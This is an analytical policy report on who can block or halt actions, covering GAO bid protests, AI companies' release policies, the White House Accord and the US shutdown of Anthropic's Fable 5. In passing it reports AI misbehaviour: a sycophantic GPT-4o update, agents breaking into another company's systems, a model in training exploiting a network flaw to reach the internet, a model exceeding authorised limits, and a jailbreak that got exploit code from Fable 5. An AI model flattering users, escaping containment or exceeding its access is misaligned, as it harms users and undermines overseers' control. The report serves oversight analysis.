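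GAO received 1,587 cases in fiscal 2026 and decided 412 on their merits, according to National Law Review's *GAO’s FY 2026 Bid Protest Report* (2026). It upheld 43 protests, or 10% of those it decided, which Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026) calls the lowest rate in annual reports going back to 2001. But protesters got some relief in 50% of cases, mostly because agencies chose to correct the problem before GAO ruled. That share has stayed between 50% and 57% for five years.

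A 50% relief rate shows that the threat of a pause and a decision changes what agencies do, but not that half of the disputed contracts were unlawful. Agencies don't have to explain why they back down, and some may find it easier to redo a small step than to wait for a ruling. The process takes little work for GAO because losing bidders find and report the problems. A losing bidder may have selfish reasons to protest, though, especially if it holds the old contract and expects to keep working during the delay.

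GAO met its deadline in every case in fiscal 2026, and no agency failed to carry out its recommendations. That is a better record than GAO's ordinary recommendations have. The comparison is a little unfair, because a protest concerns one contract and a specific fix, while an ordinary recommendation may require an agency to rebuild a whole system. But the stay probably helps, because an agency waiting for its contract has a reason to resolve the dispute that it lacks when the programme is already running.

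Bid protests filed with the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO) fell by 39% between 2016 and fiscal 2025, according to Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics*, even though a protest alone can stop a contract. Some protesters have probably moved to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims.

### What the power prevented and what it cost

| Place | Power before the act | Clearest effect | What became of the power |
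|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | Refuse an advertisement | Kept out ads that later governments could run | The legislature replaced the auditor's judgment with a narrow list in 2015 |
| Australia | Report to the minister before launch | Made departments check campaigns against the guidelines | The government ended the role in less than two years |
| Italy | Refuse to register a government act | Stopped the Messina bridge in October 2025 | A 2026 law set binding deadlines for contract checks and counts silence as consent |
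| Portugal | Refuse a contract its visa | Made contracts above €750,000 wait for review | The government moved to raise the threshold to €10 million |
| United States | Hold a contract while GAO decides | Half of the cases in fiscal 2026 brought some relief | The stay remains in force |

The power to block changed what governments did, most clearly in Ontario and Italy. Italy's government attacked the court in October, but by February it was promising to collect the opinions and assessments that the court had found missing. A recommendation seems very unlikely to have had the same effect on a project that the prime minister and her deputy both wanted. The court prevented an act it had found unlawful, though whether that act was also bad depends on one's view of the bridge.

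Retaliation is harder to measure. Ontario comes closest to a clear case, because the government weakened the test that had restrained it. In Australia the auditor's critics had serious arguments, and in Italy and Portugal much of the pressure came from a general wish for faster decisions. A veto that slows thousands of routine contracts creates opposition even if it is never used to block anything important.

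The American stay may have lasted because it restricts the government so little. It ends automatically, an agency can override it in an emergency, and it affects procurement officials more than national leaders. Losing bidders also have a financial interest in keeping it. In Ontario, only the opposition had a comparable interest in the advertising rules, and it lost that interest once it took office. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

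Deadlines helped in the United States, but a deadline can also weaken the check if, as under Italy's new rule, silence counts as consent once time runs out. During the 43-day government shutdown of late 2025, GAO stopped handling protests and extended its deadlines by a day for every day it was closed, which affected 249 cases. Under Italy's rule, some of those contracts could have gone ahead without review. An AI developer would prefer the Italian rule, and an understaffed regulator might find it convenient too.

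### How far these cases resemble an AI release

A government advertisement is among the easiest things an overseer could be asked to approve. The auditor can watch all of it in a minute, and its effect on the public depends mostly on its content. If the auditor refuses, the government can cut a line and submit it again. An AI model's outputs aren't fixed in advance, so an overseer could examine it for weeks and still miss a dangerous use. Mistakenly approving a model is also much worse, because Larkfield cannot recall Heron's weights the way a government can take an ad off the air.

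Ontario's experience is still useful for deciding how to write the approval standard. The 2015 list was quick to apply and left little room for argument, but it allowed most of what the old rule had forbidden. Similarly, if a rule let AI developers release any model that passed a fixed set of tests, developers would know what was required, but a model that was dangerous in a way the tests didn't cover would be approved.

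The bridge's stakes are closer to an AI model's, but a bridge takes years to build, so a few months of checking is a small part of the schedule. The American limit of 100 days would be long for an AI company. Larkfield sent its file on Heron to the overseer in week 8 and planned to launch in week 11. A 100-day review could hold the model until about week 22.

Some of the Italian court's work would transfer more easily to AI oversight because it involved comparing documents. Franchi found two cost figures that did not match, and an AI overseer could catch Heron's mismatched version numbers in the same way, without running its own tests. Such checks are fast and do not require agreement on how dangerous a model is, but they would miss any danger that the developer's tests had missed.

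In all five cases the auditor was checking the government, and a government with a majority can change the law that restrains it, as Ontario's did. An AI company can lobby against a statute but cannot repeal it, so a public regulator with a veto would be better protected from the company it oversees than Ontario's auditor was from the cabinet. A company's own safety team would be much less protected, because the executives whose decisions it checks can also rewrite its powers.

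## Who inside an AI company can stop a release?

AI companies sometimes hold models back, even though their executives can overrule their safety teams. The largest developers have published rules on how they decide whether to release a model. The table shows who can stop a release under five companies' safety policies. It leaves out a board of directors' general power to overrule or dismiss executives.

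| Company | Who decides on a release | Who advises | Who else can refuse or reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names | The Safety Advisory Group | The board and its Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Staff experts, and sometimes outside reviewers | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in one situation |
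| Google DeepMind (2025 policy) | Internal councils, once a model reaches a danger threshold | The teams that prepare the safety case | No one named |
| Meta (2025 policy) | A leadership team | Research and product teams, and other reviewers | No one named |
| Microsoft (2025 policy) | Executive officers or their delegates | The staff who recommend deployment | No one named |

### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

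The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to release publicly. It also covers AI agents that are a big step forward, even if only staff will use them, and some changes to existing models, such as publishing their weights. It tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement.

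Staff run automated tests on a model and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The group judges whether the model has reached the "High" level, meaning it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, or the "Critical" level, meaning it could create a new kind of threat. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. After reading a report on those safeguards, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards.

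The chief executive or a delegate then makes the final decision and may accept whatever risk remains. They can also decide without the group, so a slow or hesitant group cannot "filibuster" a launch. They appoint its members for one-year terms and choose its chair. The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a doubtful case. At Larkfield, such a group could have insisted on reviewing the changed version of Heron, but the chief executive could still have rejected its advice.

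The board's Safety and Security Committee has more power. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee would become independent, with authority to delay launches over safety concerns, as Peters reported for The Verge. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, set terms for not objecting. Under them, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it.

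The committee's power is the closest thing to a veto in the five companies' rules, but a release doesn't have to wait for its consent. Company leaders brief the committee on major releases, and if it lacks the time or information to step in, the model is released. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) is similarly loose, stating that safety determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. Outsiders also can't easily judge how the committee uses its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

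OpenAI (2026) published a second policy in May to show how it complies with laws in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* forbids deploying a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But it refers to the Preparedness Framework for how the company makes deployment decisions, so the chief executive still has the final say on whether the risk is acceptable. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes.

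### Anthropic's two decision-makers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in 2026, gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy and whose duties include approving relevant deployment decisions. Staff experts draft a report on the risks of the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment. The approval procedure has no tie-break if they disagree. An officer who refused approval would have a good argument based on the policy's text, but would be opposing the head of the company.

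Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally hear about the decision afterwards. The Trust is an independent body that can choose a majority of the company's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company. Both must approve a risk report only when the decision to go ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little danger because other companies' models are already creating it.

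That is a real right to refuse, and it covers an argument that will appeal strongly to a company under competitive pressure. But the board and Trust approve the periodic risk report, which Anthropic does not produce for each new model, so their approval need not come before a given launch.

In April 2026, the Trust also gained the power to request an outside review of a risk report, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). These powers help it find out about problems, but to stop a launch outside the marginal-risk case, it would have to work through the directors it appoints. That would probably be too slow for a release only weeks away.

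### Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft

The other three companies leave the decision with management. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a safety case, a written argument that the safeguards are good enough, for a model that has reached a critical capability level. The model can become generally available only after a corporate governance body accepts that argument. This body can therefore block a general release, but it is part of the company that wants to release the model.

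Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team reviews the evidence and can then ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), staff recommend a deployment, and the executive officers in charge of AI governance make the final decision. Neither policy gives the testers a right to refuse a release.

An adviser without a veto can still have a lot of influence if executives usually follow the advice. Companies don't publish how often that happens, so the best available evidence comes from a few releases that went wrong or did not happen.

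### The GPT-4o update that testers doubted

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged them when they were angry or impulsive. OpenAI published an account a week later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to weigh good results against a vague worry. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. None of the people with doubts could delay the launch, and the executives who could had little reason to.

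OpenAI began rolling back the update on 28 April, which took about a day. The rollback was quick because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, but it didn't help users who had already acted on the model's encouragement.

The company then said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and problems with personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try new versions early.

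The new rules changed what counts as a reason to stop a release, but not who decides. A tester who senses something wrong with a model now has a better argument, but still needs an executive to accept it. The Safety Advisory Group probably wouldn't have helped either, since flattery is not one of the three dangers it tracks, and it reviews updates to existing models mainly when their abilities rise unexpectedly.

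### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a much more capable model that it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger security controls. It was already dealing with the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents had broken into another company's systems during a July test.

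On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It was still delaying its largest planned run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The run restarted on 28 August. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Unlike a pause of a few weeks, this is a large and lasting expense.

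Astra still launched less than four weeks after the first warning. On 1 September OpenAI classed it as Critical for cyberattacks, the first of its models to reach that level, and on 3 September began releasing it to selected organisations. OpenAI restricted some of the work on Astra as well as the model itself. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers gets the model's full cyber abilities.

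In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might already have reached that level, it was still rewriting the framework.

Executives can also reorganise the people who apply such rules. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter, whereas there could be no such doubt about whether Ontario still had an Auditor General.

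A second incident led to a longer stop. On 20 September, a model in training used a flaw in how OpenAI's network looked up internet addresses to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November account. OpenAI also built a "control room" that can cut off a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop command. The command works in the systems that run the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own off switch.

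On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI confirmed in November that it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. It has not published the cost of the delay, but it is expensive to train a model and then be unable to sell it.

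This is the clearest case of an AI company stopping a release for safety reasons. The evidence came from the company's own tests and concerned a kind of failure that had already caused OpenAI serious trouble twice in three months. OpenAI describes the decision as the company's, so it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, the board's committee insisted on it, or the chief executive simply agreed that the model wasn't ready.

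A veto makes a difference only when the overseer and the executives disagree. After the summer of 2026, OpenAI's executives had strong reasons of their own to be careful, because politicians were investigating the company and another escape would have been very damaging. A decision made under those conditions is weak evidence of what would happen to a dangerous model in a year with less scrutiny and a competitor about to launch. In the GPT-4o case, the testers and the decision-makers did see the evidence differently, and the decision-makers' view prevailed.

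OpenAI has since added more points at which someone can block a model. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the Journal's report, also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These checks cover internal deployment too, but the company is still reviewing itself.

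### Meta's delay of Muse

The evidence on Meta is much thinner. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that AI companies did not need to slow down together, so he had a reason to present Meta as able to restrain itself. Without the test results or the cost of the delay, it is hard to tell whether safety staff persuaded him or the model was late for several reasons.

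Zuckerberg also controls most of Meta's shareholder votes. Even the board would struggle to overrule him on a release, because he can replace its members.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A public promise can partly substitute for an overseer. If a company has said it will stop a release under certain conditions, staff and outsiders can hold it to that promise without any formal power.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to reduce the risk by temporary means if it couldn't implement the required safeguards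 at once.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the general pledge with a narrower one. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. In April the company clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, though this doesn't commit it to doing so.

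Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* gives several reasons for the change. The danger thresholds were less clear than the company had expected, regulation was moving slowly, and one company could hardly meet the requirements for the highest levels alone. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

Anthropic did have difficulty with its thresholds. Two weeks before the change, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. A promise to stop at a threshold is difficult to keep if nobody can say where the threshold is. OpenAI faced the same problem with Astra and applied tighter controls when it could not rule out the Critical level. Unclear thresholds alone therefore don't explain why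 a company would give up the pledge, and the argument about competitors must be most of the explanation.

OpenAI makes a smaller allowance for competitors. Under its Preparedness Framework, it may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

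Critics think Anthropic gave up the most important part of its policy. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed the new version among his reasons for doubting the company, because it abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied with a list of steps the company had taken to its own disadvantage, including delaying its Mythos model and filtering biological content very aggressively. The blogger thezvi, who reported the exchange in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these steps had disadvantaged the company, but thought other considerations had forced Anthropic to act in several cases.

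Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes restrains itself. But a record of voluntary restraint can't show what happens when the company doesn't want to hold back, which is the subject of Calvin's complaint. The old pledge was also a weak protection, since Anthropic could rewrite it. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust, and neither kept the pledge in place.

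Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. He wants legislation that slows the most advanced work at every company, so that no company is disadvantaged by pausing alone. Until such a law exists, the decision whether to release an Anthropic model remains mostly with him and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

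### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which makes the Grok models. Microsoft was not among them. The agreement is one page long and voluntary. As described in Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), it has four layers:

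- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work and fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor that assesses whether the controls are working properly;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

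The Accord does not give any of these bodies a veto over a release. The internal team can repair a control, which is more than an auditor normally does, but the Accord does not give the team the right to hold a model until the repair is finished. The auditor can investigate and report. The committee has an oversight role, and a company could decide that this includes stopping a launch, but the Accord doesn't require the company to do so.

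The auditor's task is also narrower than judging whether a model is safe to release. It checks whether the company's controls work as intended, much as GAO did with federal agencies after 1950. If Larkfield's monitoring worked perfectly but Heron was far better at hacking than Larkfield realised, the auditor could truthfully give the controls a good report, and Larkfield would release Heron.

Crowell & Moring note that the Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its commitments into law, but only "over time". For now, a company that breaks them risks embarrassment and perhaps the government's displeasure. This threat may be significant while the President is personally associated with the agreement, but it depends on the government noticing the breach and wanting to object.

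On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates, Reuters reported, citing a White House statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date to review compliance.

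OpenAI says its November agreements with four outside evaluators, who will work inside the company, support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators can examine models and report what they find.

An auditor can start work up to a month before the minimum standards are due, so its first reports may cover whether controls exist and run, and leave until later whether they are strict enough. The board committees will also start with very different powers. OpenAI's can already halt a release under the Delaware terms, while the Accord lets each other signatory decide whether its committee can do more than read the reports.

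## What have governments done to check or halt AI models?

The Accord gives the US government no power over releases, but officials had already shown in June 2026 that they could stop one without such power. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to shut down its two most capable models three days after their launch. Two weeks later, the White House got OpenAI to delay the public release of GPT-5.6. Both happened within a month of an executive order in which President Trump disclaimed any power to license AI models. The European Union has written rules for restricting a model after release, Britain tests models by agreement, and China requires registration that works much like a veto.

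### Thirty days of voluntary access

President Biden ordered frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, and Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025 (Loesel, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, 2026). The Commerce Department's testing unit, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), kept testing new models from Anthropic and OpenAI by agreement. Other leading developers joined in May 2026. These agreements gave the testers access before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

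The White House became more interested in testing after Anthropic announced Mythos. In May the New York Times reported that officials were considering a review of new models by several agencies before release. Loesel thought this would amount to government sign-off. An earlier draft of the resulting order gave the government 90 days with a model. The final version, which Trump signed on 2 June as Executive Order 14409, cut this to at most 30 days and made the process voluntary.

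The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer can ask for this decision while still working on a model. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and choose those partners together with officials.

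The 30 days come before the limited preview, which may be well before the public launch. Larkfield's preview of Heron began in week 7, so the government could have had the model from the end of week 2. That head start would have been useful, but if Larkfield was still changing Heron then, the government would also have tested an early version and could have missed the same problem.

The order's section on frontier models ends by stating that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. But a general clause near the end of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. That clause turned out to matter more, because the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

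The Congressional Research Service saw other gaps. Developers can decline to take part, the NSA may define covered models narrowly, and 30 days may not be long enough to find the risks. The threshold also depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that is poor at hacking but very good at helping people make a biological weapon could fall outside it.

### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that use it to defend software. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking.

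A source close to Anthropic, cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), said the company told the government the planned launch date of Fable 5 several times and officials did not object. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to get around the model's safeguards.

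Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable to get past its safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about another matter, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. At least five other companies also contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios.

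At about 1 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, an Anthropic source said. Hours of calls did not settle the matter. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. In it, Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to a copy described in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

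The letter did not ban Americans from using Fable. But US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the restriction covered foreign residents and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. By about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

Fable did not become available again until 1 July. Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the first weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks had reached an impasse. Press accounts said that officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think no developer can currently build. Anthropic instead trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more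 often, which inconveniences ordinary users.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

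### Three explanations for the shutdown

Lutnick's letter cited laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but it did not explain why Fable needed controls. The fullest official explanation came from David Sacks, a White House adviser, in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then imposed the controls reluctantly, and he denied that they were linked to an earlier dispute with the company. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, according to Semafor's unnamed sources, the government also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak.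 Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the suspicion.

Anthropic accepts that Amazon got past a safeguard but thinks the bypass hardly mattered. It describes the technique as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws, which is ordinary work for people who defend software. Many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The company argues that if recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak became the general rule, it would stop nearly all new releases by every frontier developer.

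Critics suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government had responded by labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk", the first time it had done this to an American company. Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that nobody had explained why only Anthropic's models were treated this way.

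The published evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, thought the government's response was far out of line with the report's contents, but Anthropic had given it to her. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI belongs to the department that ordered the shutdown, so it had little reason to flatter Anthropic, but this is still Anthropic's summary of its view. The government has not published its own analysis, so its case is hard to assess.

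The motive is less clear. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not reach the bar set by Mythos, which would explain why only Anthropic got a letter. The Washington Post also reported an older security worry. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The Post reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If that is right, the jailbreak triggered the order but was not its only cause. A grudge may also have made officials less patient.

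Sacks and Anthropic also give different accounts of the afternoon, but both could be largely true. Anthropic needed more than two weeks to build the new classifier, test it with the government and get its model back, so an offer to "fix or withdraw" with 90 minutes left amounted to a demand to withdraw.

### A recall under an export law

The government most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security. The act lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has often sent such letters to American chip companies about specific customers in China, but it had never used one to cover every foreigner, including those living in the United States.

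Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He argued that Lutnick relied on powers that weren't designed for publicly available AI systems, especially where users only send requests to a model and never receive a copy of it. Courts have also treated published computer code as protected speech, so the order might have violated the First Amendment. No court decided either point, because Anthropic complied and negotiated.

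The export law was also a poor match for the danger, because an American could misuse a jailbroken Fable as easily as a foreign criminal could. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have obeyed the letter of the order by cutting off only foreigners, leaving the same flaw open to every US citizen. The order protected Americans from misuse by other Americans only because the company had no such check.

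In practice, Lutnick's letter was a withdrawal, since Fable had already been on the market for three days. It then became something close to a pre-release veto, because Anthropic needed Lutnick's agreement to relaunch the model. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Lutnick's post on X about the government's work to "analyze and approve Fable 5", a phrase that suggests companies need approval.

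The shutdown took effect within hours because Anthropic had never published Fable's weights. But if Anthropic's tests are right, the abilities that worried officials were still available in other models. One of the models that found the same vulnerabilities was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and the US Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic will not lead Moonshot to withdraw it.

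### The request about GPT-5.6

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, was almost ready while Fable was still offline. The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials wanted to evaluate the security of new models while still working out how to do so under the June order.

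OpenAI agreed, and the limited preview began on 26 June with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company called the arrangement voluntary and short-term and said it should not become the "long-term default". Altman wrote on X that the process was not quite what OpenAI considered optimal.

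OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration was lifting its limits on the model. A White House official disputed that there had been any "green light", saying OpenAI did not need one.

The official was legally correct. The June order provides for government access before a preview and for help in choosing partners, but it does not let anyone postpone the public launch. However, OpenAI received the request about twelve days after the government had forced its main rival to turn off its best model. An administration official had also just told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, including a wish to help officials prepare, and Altman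 told staff that a limited preview was the best way to reach a wide release soon. Still, refusing would have been very risky for a company in that position.

### A framework that the public cannot read

The order gave agencies until 1 August to write the rules for voluntary review. An official told CBS News that they met the deadline. But the White House would not disclose what the framework contains, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

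Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that large developers had seen a preview of the framework but most open-source developers had not, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

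There is a reasonable case for keeping part of it secret. If the NSA published its hacking tests, a developer could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn what the government worries about most. That argument supports keeping the tests secret, and perhaps the exact threshold. It is a much weaker argument for withholding the deadlines, the responsible officials, a company's options if it disagrees, or whether "voluntary" means a company can refuse.

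Secrecy also favours companies that already have contacts in government. OpenAI can ask what the government expects, while a university group or small company about to publish a model's weights may not know that the framework applies to it. Nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights, so these are the releases for which the government has the most reason to explain its rules in advance.

By late September the White House's emphasis had changed. Crowell & Moring contrast the June plan for government scrutiny before release with the "self-policing" that Trump praised when he signed the Accord. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency body created on 4 October, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities 120 days later, in early February 2027. Congress is also considering bills that would require testing before release.

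### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose AI models. Developers have had duties under it since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies with the largest models must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the most serious risks, but they do not need its consent to launch.

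The Commission's main powers apply after a model is on the market. It can demand documents and access to a model, and it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these measures, it can open a formal dialogue with the company and make any resulting promises binding. A developer that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

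These powers are new and have little track record. No Commission order restricting or withdrawing a general-purpose model appears to be public, and companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. It is therefore unclear how quickly the Commission could act in an emergency. A process with requests for information, an evaluation and a dialogue would be much fairer to a developer than a 90-minute ultimatum, but it would probably take longer than an afternoon.

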